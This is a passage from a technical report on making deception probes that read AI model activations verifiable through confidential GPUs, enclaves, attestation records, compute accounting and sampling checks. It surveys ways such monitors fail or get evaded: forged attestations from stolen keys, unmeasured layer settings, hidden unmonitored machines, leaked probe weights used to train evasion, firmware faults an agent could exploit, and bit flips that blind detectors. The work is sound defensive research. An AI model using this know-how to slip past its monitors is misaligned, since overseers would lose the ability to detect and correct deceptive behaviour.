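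Customers can already rent many of the components. As of June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Google's Confidential Space and Microsoft's Azure Confidential VMs among them. These run protected software, but the customer has to build the AI service. Tinfoil sells a finished service with models already running in enclaves. In either case, someone would still have to add the probe.

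### Sending activations to a separate enclave

An operator with older GPUs could leave the model where it is and put only the probe in an enclave. The GPU computes the activation, and the serving software copies it to the host's memory and sends it to the enclave, which may be on another machine. The enclave scores the activation, applies the alarm policy and signs the result.

The connections can carry the data. In the Blackwell benchmark, the ordinary link between host and GPU carried 51.6 GB a second towards the GPU. If it does about as well in the other direction, it could carry even the 13 GB from all 80 layers. A fast network card can carry about 100 GB a second.

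The margin is smaller if the operator also protects the model by running it on confidential GPUs. The encrypted link carried about 10 GB a second in one test and 3.5 GB a second in another. Sending one layer's activations would use 2% to 5% of that capacity, but activations from all 80 layers would not fit through one GPU's link. If the model were split over four GPUs, each GPU's link could carry a quarter of the load, about 3.3 GB a second.

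The size of each transfer also matters, because every small encrypted transfer takes 3 to 6 microseconds to set up. At 10,000 tokens per second, sending each token's activations from 80 layers separately would take 2.4 to 4.8 seconds of setup for every second of output. Grouping the tokens into larger transfers solves this. With 64 users served at once, one layer produces about 1 MB per step, which is large enough to send efficiently.

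The harder problem is binding the probe's input to the model's actual computation, because the operator's software could still send the enclave false activations. The enclave could catch this by recomputing some of the model's work, but that would use up much of the computation saved by running only the probe there.

A separate enclave is small enough for an auditor to read all its code, and the operator could update the serving software without changing the enclave. It would suit a laboratory that trusts its own staff and mainly wants to keep the probe out of an agent's reach, as long as the agent can't take over the model's server too.

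### A guarantee processor sealed in beside the chip

The guarantee processor comes from the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) proposals. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) is a memo that called for research, with the hope of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out the engineering in more detail. In their strongest version, all data and instructions for the accelerator must pass through an "interlock" inside the sealed housing. The guarantee processor can inspect this traffic, sign a certificate that a rule has been met, and stop the chip if it hasn't.

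The interlock was designed for rules such as a limit on training computation. A probe needs activations, and whether those reach the interlock depends on how the operator divides the model between housings. If the whole model fits inside one housing, the activations from its middle layers never leave it. If the first 40 layers run in one housing and the last 40 in another, one layer's activation crosses the boundary for every token, and the probe can read only that layer.

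To read any other layer, the guarantee processor would have to read the accelerator's memory. Petrie and Aarne think it probably could, because NVIDIA already lets outside devices read GPU memory directly. But an accelerator constantly overwrites its memory, and an H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB a second with its main memory, while its connection to the rest of the server carries only 128 GB a second. The accelerator's software would therefore have to keep each activation in an agreed place until the probe had read it, so the verifier would again have to trust that software.

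The guarantee processor would have plenty of computing power for a probe. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip, which takes far more computing power than a linear probe needs.

Building the processor into new accelerators would take years. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Replacing a server's network card or using a spare expansion slot would be quicker. Replacing the card is practical, since Amazon already fits its own network cards in NVIDIA's large rack systems. An attacker could more easily fool a device in a spare slot, however, by faking the data on its way there. NVIDIA's confidential mode also currently blocks outside devices from reading GPU memory,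 so an operator could not use confidential mode with such a device unless changes were made, probably by NVIDIA.

Nobody has a firm price for the system. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a 1–2% rise in data-centre costs might start to count as a significant burden, or 5% if regulation required the system. The housing is particularly difficult because it has to keep out tools while letting out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering among the problems that still need research. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use, which falls far short of reading its activations.

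The attraction is coverage. A guarantee processor could refuse to let its chip run anything without an approved monitor, which an enclave can't do.

### A classifier built into the accelerator

Activations would travel the shortest distance if the detector were built into the circuits that do the model's arithmetic. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design. Counters inside the accelerator read each layer's activations as the chip computes them and reduce them to a few statistics, such as their average, their spread and the share of values close to zero. A tiny neural network next to the counters compares these statistics with the model's normal behaviour. Only the network's verdict, which can halt the computation, leaves the chip.

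BARE-AI is designed to catch bit-flip attacks, in which someone changes individual bits of a model's stored weights, for instance by electrically disturbing the memory chip. In one attack the paper cites, flipping just 13 of 93 million bits cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. BARE-AI does not look for deception, which can occur even when a model's weights are intact.

Most of BARE-AI's statistics would be of little use to a deception probe because they ignore the order of the numbers in an activation. The probe in the earlier example, with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and a constant of −0.5, gave the activation (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.6. Swapping the first two numbers gives (−1, 2, 0.5), which has the same average, spread and share of values near zero, but the probe's score falls to −0.8 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.9. BARE-AI also measures how far activations drift from a stored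 profile. This might show that the swapped activation is unusual, but not whether the change is related to deception.

BARE-AI detected attacks with more than 90% accuracy on most of the image models and between 74% and 95% on language models. The generative language models it was tested on had at most about a billion parameters. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the detection circuit would add less than 4% to the chip's area, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to the model's response time. These hardware estimates are for a much smaller network than the three combined classifiers that produced the accuracy figures, which were tested in software on an ordinary GPU. The area comparison also uses a small research chip for image recognition, so the percentages may not hold for a data-centre GPU.

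BARE-AI suggests that reading activations inside a chip might take few extra resources. A linear probe for one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model would need 16 KB for its weights, which is more than the few kilobytes BARE-AI uses but still tiny. Binding would be excellent, because the probe could read the same values that the next layer receives. But the chip would need a way to identify which layer of which model it was computing, and nobody could add the circuit to existing GPUs.

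### Which design to build

| | Same confidential GPU | Separate enclave | Guarantee processor | Built-in classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Good, if the serving software is sound | Weak without recomputation | Good for data that crosses the interlock, uncertain for other layers | Potentially the best |
| **Coverage** | Only work run in the enclave | Only activations the operator sends | Potentially everything on equipped chips | Potentially everything on equipped chips |
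| **Existing chips** | Only those with a confidential mode | Almost any | Possible with a new network card or plug-in device | No |
| **Cost** | About 1–3% of speed when well configured, more for short answers | Copying and network traffic, plus any recomputation | No firm estimate | Under 4% of area and about 10% delay in BARE-AI's estimates |
| **Readiness** | Components on sale | Components on sale | Early prototypes, none for activations | Circuit design for a different purpose |

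An operator who wants a monitor soon has to choose between the two designs that use enclaves. If an outsider has to trust the result, the confidential GPU is clearly better and worth the extra 1–3%, because a separate enclave can't verify where its activations came from. A separate enclave makes sense for older GPUs, or as a first step while engineers adapt the serving software.

Neither solves the coverage problem, but solving it might not require a guarantee processor that reads activations. Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler arrangement in which a chip's built-in software stops it from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing its licence. Auditors could make each renewal depend on evidence that the chip had followed the rules. For a confidential GPU, that evidence could be a complete set of signed records from the probe. This might work on existing chips, but the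 manufacturer would have to write and sign the software update, and a skilled attacker with physical access might still bypass the licensing.

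## Proving that the approved probe ran on the model that gave the answer

A signed record from the probe is useful to an auditor only if it connects one score to one answer from one known model. An attestation doesn't do this by itself. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write its simplest form as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce).

Here σ is the signature, and the nonce is a random value that the verifier has just chosen. The nonce shows that the report is new, because nobody could have signed that value before the verifier chose it. But the signed statement contains nothing about the model, the answer or the score. The enclave's software has to add those, in an order that prevents the operator from swapping any of them.

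### From the code to a signed score

The enclave starts by measuring its own software. For a monitor, that includes the serving program, the code that passes the activation to the probe, and every setting that affects either. Gloria Z recommends loading only an operating system kernel, a startup program and the application. Remote logins and package managers would give an intruder ways to change the software later.

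The model's weights are usually secret, so they can't be part of the public software. The enclave loads them separately, hashes them in protected memory and adds the hash to its evidence, then does the same with the detector package. Gloria Z warns that a hash taken too early, for instance before the software compresses the weights to a lower precision, may not describe the model that runs.

*PAL*M* reports that hashing a model with 8 billion parameters took about 27 seconds, which raised the time to answer a single prompt from 14.5 seconds to 43.3. In a session of 50 prompts, the same delay raised the total only from 227 seconds to 256. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would take about four minutes to hash, which is acceptable at startup but not before every answer.

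The model's owner releases the weights only after checking the enclave's attestation. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave generates a new key pair and includes the public key in that attestation. The owner encrypts the weights with this key so that only that enclave can read them. An approver could deliver the probe the same way. Outsiders would see the probe's hash, but the operator would never see the probe's weights, which would make it harder to train a model that evades the probe.

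Only then does the enclave accept a request, along with a nonce from the verifier. The model writes its answer, the probe scores the activations, and the enclave combines everything into one hash:

d = Hash(nonce, model, detector package, input, output, score).

The chip signs d together with the measurement. This single signature has to cover both the answer and the score. If the enclave signed them separately, the operator could attach the low score of a harmless request to a harmful answer.

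### A sample record

No published system issues exactly this record, which combines the fields that PAL*M signs for one answer with those a probe would need. The values are invented and continue the example of the agent asked to repair a failing test.

| Field | Example | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave measurement | 91c4… | Compares it with the hash of the published software |
| Firmware versions | Processor 4.2, GPU 7.1 | Rejects versions with known security faults |
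| GPU attestation | Signed token, confidential mode on | Checks that a genuine GPU did the work in protected mode |
| Model hash | 3fa0… | Looks for this model, including its tokenizer, among those tested with the probe |
| Detector package hash | b72e… | Checks it against the approver's signature |
| Nonce | 58d1… | Compares it with the value it sent |
| Input hash | e60b… | Hashes the request and any earlier conversation, then compares |
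| Output hash | 07d9… | Hashes the answer and compares |
| Score and decision | Highest token score 0.6, threshold 0, alarm | Checks that the decision follows the package's alarm policy |
| Signature | a41f… | Traces it to the manufacturers' certificates |

The record contains no text, so an auditor can check most of it without reading the conversation. Only someone who has the request and the answer can check the input and output hashes. A customer has both, but a company's internal agents have no outside user to check the hashes or supply a nonce. For these agents, the verifier could issue a new nonce every hour and ask to see the text behind a few randomly chosen records.

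If every field matches and the signature is genuine, the verifier can identify the program that produced the score. It can also identify the model and detector package that program used, provided the program does what its source code appears to do.

### What happened when researchers built most of this for text

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, published in March 2026, tested much of this chain with a monitor that reads text. Researchers from Sahara AI and the University of Southern California ran the open-source agent OpenClaw, which uses tools and answers messages online, in an AWS Nitro Enclave, which Amazon rents to customers. The enclave measured a public program that intercepted the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs and applied a guardrail to them. The developer's private agent loaded afterwards.

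GPT-5.1 wrote the answers. The researchers tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki picks out factual claims and checks them by searching the web.

They then simulated a dishonest developer by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification caught every change. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so the result shows that the team built the system correctly, but not how it would fare against someone looking for a flaw in the program.

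The enclave slowed every step:

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The paper attributes the slowdown to encryption and to the extra software that carries network traffic in and out of the enclave.

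The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. Most of the difference is due to the size of the machine, because a Nitro enclave has to hold all its software in memory. A company that already rents large GPU servers wouldn't see its bill rise by the same factor.

The guardrail, Llama Guard, was the weak part. It detected 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. The enclave would have signed a valid record for each mistake. The paper therefore warns against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof that an agent is safe. It adds that a malicious developer can study an open-source guardrail and find ways around it. A secret probe with a public hash might be harder to get around, but users would then have to trust whoever tested it.

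The demonstration on Telegram, a messaging service, also failed to bind the answer to the question. A user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched cryptocurrency token, and the agent advised against it and attached an attestation. In this version, the signed data covered the answer but not the question, so the developer could have presented the same record as the reply to a different question. Leaving out the input would be worse for a probe, because the model's activations depend on the whole input.

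### What changes when the guardrail reads activations

In the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on outside companies' servers, which the enclave contacted over the internet. The enclave handled only text, so it had no activations to read. To replace Llama Guard with a probe, the developer would have to run the monitored model inside the protected area or find another way to verify its activations. An 8-billion-parameter model might just about run on a CPU, but a frontier model needs confidential GPUs, so its record must also include a GPU attestation.

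The evidence must also identify the model, because a probe works only with the model and layer that researchers trained it on. A text guardrail can check any agent's answers, so the experiment could leave the developer's agent unmeasured and private.

The activation also has to come from the same calculation as the answer. This is easiest to ensure when the model and the probe share a confidential GPU. The serving program can then keep a running record of the tokens and their scores, and sign both when the answer is complete. An auditor who has read the program knows that it has no other source of activations. Duddu and He also put a model and its monitor in one enclave, but their monitor looks for sensitive information in the model's output, so it doesn't need to link activations to the answer.

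At about 100 milliseconds per attestation, attesting every token separately would add about 100 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. The enclave could instead attest a signing key once at startup and use it to sign a record of each finished answer, which takes much less time. The probe could still raise an alarm partway through an answer, before the record is signed.

### Settings the measurement leaves out

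One unmeasured setting, of the kind Trail of Bits warned about in its WhatsApp audit, would be enough to make the probe useless. For example, the measured program might read the number of the layer to probe from an environment variable, which the operator sets when the program starts. If the operator changed that number from 40 to 41, the probe would read activations it was never trained on, but the measurement, the detector package and the signature would all remain valid.

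Tinfoil's design includes a hash of the configuration file in the command that starts the protected machine, and the hardware measures that command. A small program runs first, enforces the file's settings, collects the GPU's attestation and adds the results to the signed report. For the probe, it is safest for this program to take every relevant setting from the detector package and refuse to start if the operator supplies its own.

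### Programs that change after launch

A measurement describes what the enclave loaded, which may not be what it runs later. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who takes over the kernel could change programs, replace shared libraries or edit configuration files. The original measurement would still look correct. A program can also be present without running, so a verifier needs to see the probe's scores as well as its hash.

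The Proof-of-Guardrail design has a version of this problem, because the developer's agent is loaded after the measurement. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail. The paper suggests accepting only agents that consist of prompts, with no executable code. That would rule out much of what makes agents useful, so a coding agent should probably run its commands on a separate machine and send only text to the enclave.

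*Attestable Audits* runs untrusted model code in a sandbox and starts a new virtual machine with wiped memory for each user session. Restarting limits how long a hidden change can last, but it suits short conversations better than an agent that works for days, and a large model would have to reload its weights each time.

### The second virtual machine

An operator could run a second virtual machine without the monitor, and even perfect evidence about the first would not reveal it. The signed records can show that the operator described each declared job accurately and followed the rules, but not that it declared every job.

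Compute accounting tries to close this gap by comparing the declared work with what the hardware could have done. Take the data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. In a day, they could perform about 8.6 × 10^23 operations. If the 70-billion-parameter model uses 140 billion operations per token and the signed records cover 2.5 trillion tokens, the declared work comes to

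2.5 × 10^12 × 1.4 × 10^11 = 3.5 × 10^23 operations,

or about 40% of capacity.

The other 60% of capacity might go unused for ordinary reasons, since GPUs often wait for data from memory and demand falls at night. To notice 100 hidden GPUs among the 10,000, an auditor would have to know the servers' normal efficiency to within about one percentage point of capacity. If those 100 were as efficient as the declared GPUs, they could produce 25 billion unmonitored tokens a day.

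Other evidence can narrow the range. Gloria Z suggests monitoring power use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and running one. An auditor can also rerun a random sample of declared jobs to see whether they took as much computation as the operator claimed. Another test has a GPU do a quick calculation on a model's weights, which it can finish in time only if the weights are already in its memory. An operator who lied would have to keep the false account consistent with all of these checks, though each has weaknesses. For example, the counters that record a chip's activity can also reveal users' secrets.

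In the PAL*M setup, each GPU belongs to a single virtual machine at a time. An auditor with a complete list of GPUs could therefore require each one to attest at unpredictable times. The operator could still use a GPU for something else between challenges, and the auditor would never challenge chips missing from the list. Gloria Z lists complete accounting as a problem with no settled design, even for a known data centre. For now, it seems reasonable for the auditor to report the monitor's coverage as an estimate with a stated error.

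### Evidence about the model instead of each answer

In *Attestable Audits*, benchmark results come with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Each answer the model later gives carries a statement linking it to those results. This method doesn't check the answers themselves for deception, so it can't replace a probe.

An auditor could help establish that the probe works by measuring its detection and false alarm rates inside an enclave and publishing them with the hashes of the model and the detector package. A customer would then know that the probe had passed its tests on this version of the model.

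The prototype was slow because Nitro enclaves have no GPU. It ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. In the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. A confidential GPU would remove most of the difference in speed and cost.

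PAL*M takes a more general approach called property attestation, which signs statements about how an operation's outputs relate to its inputs, such as "this model produced this answer to this question". It can also connect statements, such as by showing that the model that gave an answer came from a particular round of fine-tuning. A monitor could add the statement "this probe gave this score to this model's activations at layer 40". PAL*M reports that a program for checking security protocols confirmed that an operator who controls the host can't forge or replay a statement, assuming the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as intended. For a company that already has confidential GPUs, PAL*M looks like the best starting point.

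### Checking a GPU that nobody trusts

Many GPUs have no confidential mode, but an enclave on the CPU can still check their computations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for auditing cloud providers that checks computations after they have run. It divides the model's layers into blocks, and the provider commits to a hash of the activations at each boundary between blocks. The customer then chooses some blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them from the stored activations.

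This is close to what a probe in a separate enclave needs. The operator could put a boundary at the probe's layer, so that the provider commits to the activation the probe reads. The probe's enclave would hash the activation it received, and an auditor would check that this hash matched the provider's.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how often it cheats. If the auditor checks a fraction π of all blocks and the operator has falsified k of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

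P = 1 − (1 − π)^k.

Suppose hiding an alarm means falsifying one block, and the auditor checks 1% of blocks. An operator that hides one alarm has a 1% chance of getting caught, and one that hides 100 has a 63% chance. Sampling is therefore likely to expose an operator that hides alarms often, but unlikely to expose one that hides only the most important alarm.

AFTUNE would also have to store about 300 TB a day for an 80-layer model processing 10,000 tokens a second, because with the layers in blocks of four it has 21 boundaries to save. Recording the evidence slowed the fine-tuning of two language models by 11% to 36%.

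The enclave also has to accept small mismatches, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the rounding errors during inference were too large for a meaningful check. Using 32-bit numbers made the errors thousands of times smaller but would double the storage.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, a system that checks the GPU's attention computations before using them. Attention is the part of a model in which each token takes in information from earlier ones. To check that a matrix C returned by the GPU is the product of matrices A and B, the enclave picks a secret random vector w and compares A(Bw) with Cw, which takes much less work than repeating the multiplication.

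For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product C has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). With w = (1, 2), the enclave first computes Bw = (2, 7) and then A(Bw) = (16, 34). Multiplying the correct C by w also gives (16, 34). If the GPU had returned 7 instead of 6, Cw would have been (18, 34), and the enclave would have rejected the result. The check saves no work on matrices this small, but on large ones it avoids most of the multiplications.

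VeriAttn's checks ran 11 to 20 times faster than redoing the same calculations in the enclave. In tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, they caught every error the researchers introduced, typically changes of about 1%, and rejected no correct results. On prompts of 6,000 tokens, VeriAttn was 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than an earlier method of verifying a GPU's work. Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with ordinary GPU serving, so it's unclear how much verification slows serving overall.

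The method would provide strong binding, since the verified results pass through the enclave, where a probe could read them. However, VeriAttn accepts small numerical differences. These didn't change the words the tested models produced, but nobody appears to have tested whether they could push a probe's score across its threshold. The GPU also has access to the users' text and the model's weights, so a company that needs secrecy would have to protect those separately.

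### Why zero-knowledge proofs remain costly

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust an enclave. It shows cryptographically that someone performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. A company could use one to prove that its model produced an answer while keeping the weights private, and anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer.

The proof is hard to produce because the company has to translate the model's calculation into a huge system of equations and prove that they all hold. A large model performs billions of multiplications for every token, along with operations such as exponentials that are awkward to express as equations. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which proving took 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than ten days. In Chen and colleagues'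 comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, a zero-knowledge system called zkLLM took roughly 100 times as long as VeriAttn.

A linear probe does far less computation than the model, so proving that it correctly multiplied and added 8,192 numbers would probably be practical today. But such a proof would show only that the score followed from some activation. Proving that the activation came from the model would take almost all of the computation in a full proof.

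## Judging how far the trusted hardware can be trusted

An enclave protects a probe only while the chip's secrets stay hidden from the machine's owner and the chip signs only true reports. Since 2025, researchers have broken both protections on Intel and AMD server processors, and have used a compromised Intel processor to bypass NVIDIA's attestation. AMD has patched some of these faults. Other attacks require physical access to the server, and neither Intel nor AMD tries to defend against those.

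### Physical access to memory

A server keeps most of its data in memory chips beside the processor, and an enclave encrypts whatever it stores there. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone who can open the server can defeat this protection with equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel processors that were fully updated and still had Intel's trusted status. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

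*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on an enclave on the central processor. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they could present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking the GPU. Their AI software then passed the check while running with no protection.

A stolen attestation key is about the worst thing that can happen to an activation monitor. An operator who had one could produce a validly signed record for every answer, with the right model hash, the right detector package and a low score, without ever running the probe. The operator might need to open only one server, because the stolen key can sign false reports for other machines.

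Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, and AMD plans no fix. Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors.

The vendors' position is of little use to a regulator when the AI company owns the building. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another hardware attack, disclosed in September 2026, that interferes with the contents of protected memory. Such interference could make the probe calculate with the wrong data, and the enclave would then sign a wrong score.

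### Firmware faults

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and configures a chip. A firmware fault can matter more than a physical weakness, because an AI agent that has taken over a server might exploit it without physical access to the hardware.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes such a fault in AMD's protected virtual machines. An attacker who controlled the host's software could read and change everything inside a virtual machine and forge its attestation. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD's threat model does cover a hostile host, so the company accepted the fault as a vulnerability and issued patches for three generations of processor.

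On an unpatched server, an attacker could replace the probe's weights after the enclave had attested to them, or forge the whole record. The enclave's main advantage over ordinary software is that it keeps out an agent with administrator rights, but this fault might have let such an agent in. AMD learned of the fault in August 2025 and published its guidance in April 2026. Few people knew about it in between, but a very capable agent might find such a fault on its own.

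Many firmware faults are less serious. One that AMD (2026) listed in February might let a malicious hypervisor learn some protected data. AMD scored its severity at 4.6 out of 10.

### Side channels

A side channel leaks information through observable effects of a computation, such as its timing or the parts of memory it uses. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research that traced how Intel's protected virtual machines use memory, and AMD's *SNPeek* describes a toolkit that measures similar leaks on AMD's protected virtual machines. In both cases the attacker controls the host. AMD replied that these leaks were already known and outside its threat model, though its newest processors have features that address some of them. AMD advises developers to write constant-time code, whose running time and pattern of memory access don't depend on secret data.

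A side channel could reveal a user's text or show the operator which requests set off an alarm, though it can't forge a score. A linear probe leaks little, since it multiplies the same number of values in the same order every time. The code that runs after the probe is riskier because it does something different when the score passes the threshold. To hide this difference, the enclave could do the same work and send an encrypted record of the same size after every request.

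A leak could expose anything inside the boundary, including prompts, answers, model weights, activations and the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. Nvidia's H100 also leaves the GPU's own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*, while the newer B100 encrypts both. If the probe's weights leaked, the operator could train the model until its activations no longer triggered the probe. Patching the server wouldn't fix this, so the approver would need a new probe.

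### Misuse of the vendor's keys

Someone using a vendor's own keys could produce a false report without any technical fault. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's attestation process. Each GPU combines a built-in secret key with measurements of its firmware to create the key that signs its reports, so altering the measured firmware changes the signing key. A chain of five certificates links the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate.

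This arrangement makes it hard for an operator to pass off altered firmware as genuine, but it doesn't stop someone who controls NVIDIA's certificates. None of the results above involved a vendor doing this, but *TEE.fail* shows how convincing the false attestation reports would be.

Vendors also sign the updates that change how their processors behave. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's check on these signatures was weak enough to let an attacker load malicious updates. A verifier therefore has to trust the vendor both to guard its keys and to check signatures properly.

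### A genuine chip that no longer detects anything

A detector can also fail because its circuit is damaged. In *Silent Blindness* (October 2026), Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues studied this in hardware malware detectors, which are small classifiers that use a processor's performance counters to look for malicious programs. They simulated faults in 140 detector designs. Each fault either permanently forced one decision to the same result or flipped one bit of a stored number. They then tested the damaged detector on the same 7,400 examples as the healthy one.

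Faults classed as "silent" in the paper change the detection rate and the false alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The dangerous faults are those classed as "evasion", which reduce detection by at least five percentage points while the detector keeps running. They made up 5.7% of faults in decision trees and 14.3% in the group that includes linear classifiers and small neural networks. One linear detector that read four counters had only 25 places where a fault could occur. Faults in seven of those places caused evasion, and a single flipped bit could reduce the detector's detection rate to zero.

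That is a warning for anyone planning to build a linear probe into a chip. In the three-number example, the activation (2, −1, 0.5) scored 0.6. If one flipped bit changes the first weight from 0.8 to −0.8, the score becomes −1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −2.6, and the probe raises no alarm.

A real probe has thousands of weights, so one wrong sign would usually matter less. Similarly, in the study, evasion faults fell from 46.7% to 18.8% when that type of linear detector read 16 counters instead of two. But some bits control a number's scale, and in bfloat16, flipping one of them can multiply a small weight by more than 10^38. A single number in the activation then determines every score.

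A linear probe is easy to test. The chip can regularly score a stored activation that contains no zeros and compare the result with the known answer. If weight i has changed by δ, the score changes by δ × h_i, where h_i is the activation's i-th entry, so the test detects a change to any weight unless rounding hides it. One test activation should set off the alarm and another should not, so that the test also checks the alarm circuit.

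Redundancy helps too. When ten detectors trained on different samples of the data had equal votes, no single simulated fault caused evasion in any of the four-counter designs. This takes about ten times as much circuitry, but ten probes with 16 KB of weights each would still need only 160 KB of storage.

These were simulations of malware detectors, with no tests on damaged chips, so the percentages may not hold for activation probes. Probes probably share the underlying weakness, though, because a linear probe also depends on a few stored numbers and one final comparison.

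### Repairing the weak points

The obvious remedy for firmware faults is to reject old versions. Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat a server as insecure as soon as it lacks an available patch. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a "platform info bit" beside each fix, which presumably lets a verifier confirm that the fix is installed. AMD considered that fault out of scope because exploiting it required physical access, but patched it anyway.

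Patches can take months to reach servers, though. AMD's fixes for two further attacks, Mior and Skyfall, are dated 12 August 2026. According to The Hacker News, AMD plans to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Until then, a verifier might have to choose between rejecting every record from the affected machines and accepting records that an attacker might have forged.

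No patch will stop the physical attacks on current processors. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services are starting to check that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only individual processors known to be in a safe place. Both precautions work if a separate company runs the data centre. If the AI company runs it, outsiders would need their own seals, cameras and inspections. In a MIRI working paper on verification without trusted chips, Naci Cankaya doubts that seals alone could stop a very capable adversary and assumes continuous physical monitoring.

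Another remedy is to require signatures from several independent roots of trust, so that a forger has to steal more than one key. The CPU and GPU already have separate keys, but they aren't independent enough, because Chuang's team could borrow one device's report after forging the other's. A better design would have two devices from unrelated suppliers each check the same record. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on vendors from one country, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American.

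Open silicon would let outsiders look for mistakes and back doors in a chip's design. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. But an open design can't show that the factory built what it specifies. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip without changing its layout, leaving almost nothing for an electron microscope to find.

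### Doing without trusted chips

Cankaya concludes that rival states should largely stop trying to build processors that both can trust. He argues that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He proposes instead recording what enters and leaves a group of AI servers, then checking a random sample later.

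Network taps copy the traffic on the cables and hash it. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data. When the verifier picks a hash, the operator must send the matching data to a guarded set of computers inside its own facility. These computers have no outside connection except a few controlled links. At least three computers repeat the work: one the operator trusts, one the verifier trusts and one a third party trusts. They release a result only if their outputs match. The parts that both sides must trust are simple optical components that either side can inspect, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres.

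The taps would record text, so a probe would have to run during the later check. The computers would feed the recorded text back through the model, recompute the activations and score them. To reproduce the activations exactly, they would need the model's weights, the type of GPU, the software versions, how the operator had divided the model between chips and how many requests it had processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to log it. Without exact reproduction, a score close to the threshold could fall on the wrong side of it.

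Unlike an enclave, this approach lets the verifier choose the probe after the operator has committed to the traffic. The operator can't train a model to evade a probe that doesn't exist yet, and researchers can apply a better probe to last year's records if the operator has kept the text and the old model.

### The odds and the delay

Cankaya's sampling formula assumes that every check finds a problem if there is one. A probe misses some, so the formula needs the probe's detection rate, d. If a share p of requests is harmful and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of at least one correct alarm is

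P = 1 − (1 − pd)^n.

Suppose the probe detects half of harmful requests and the verifier checks 3,000 requests a day, spread evenly and with no delay in processing.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Chance of a correct alarm in one day | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 1.6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 16 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% | 67 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.15% | 1.8 years |

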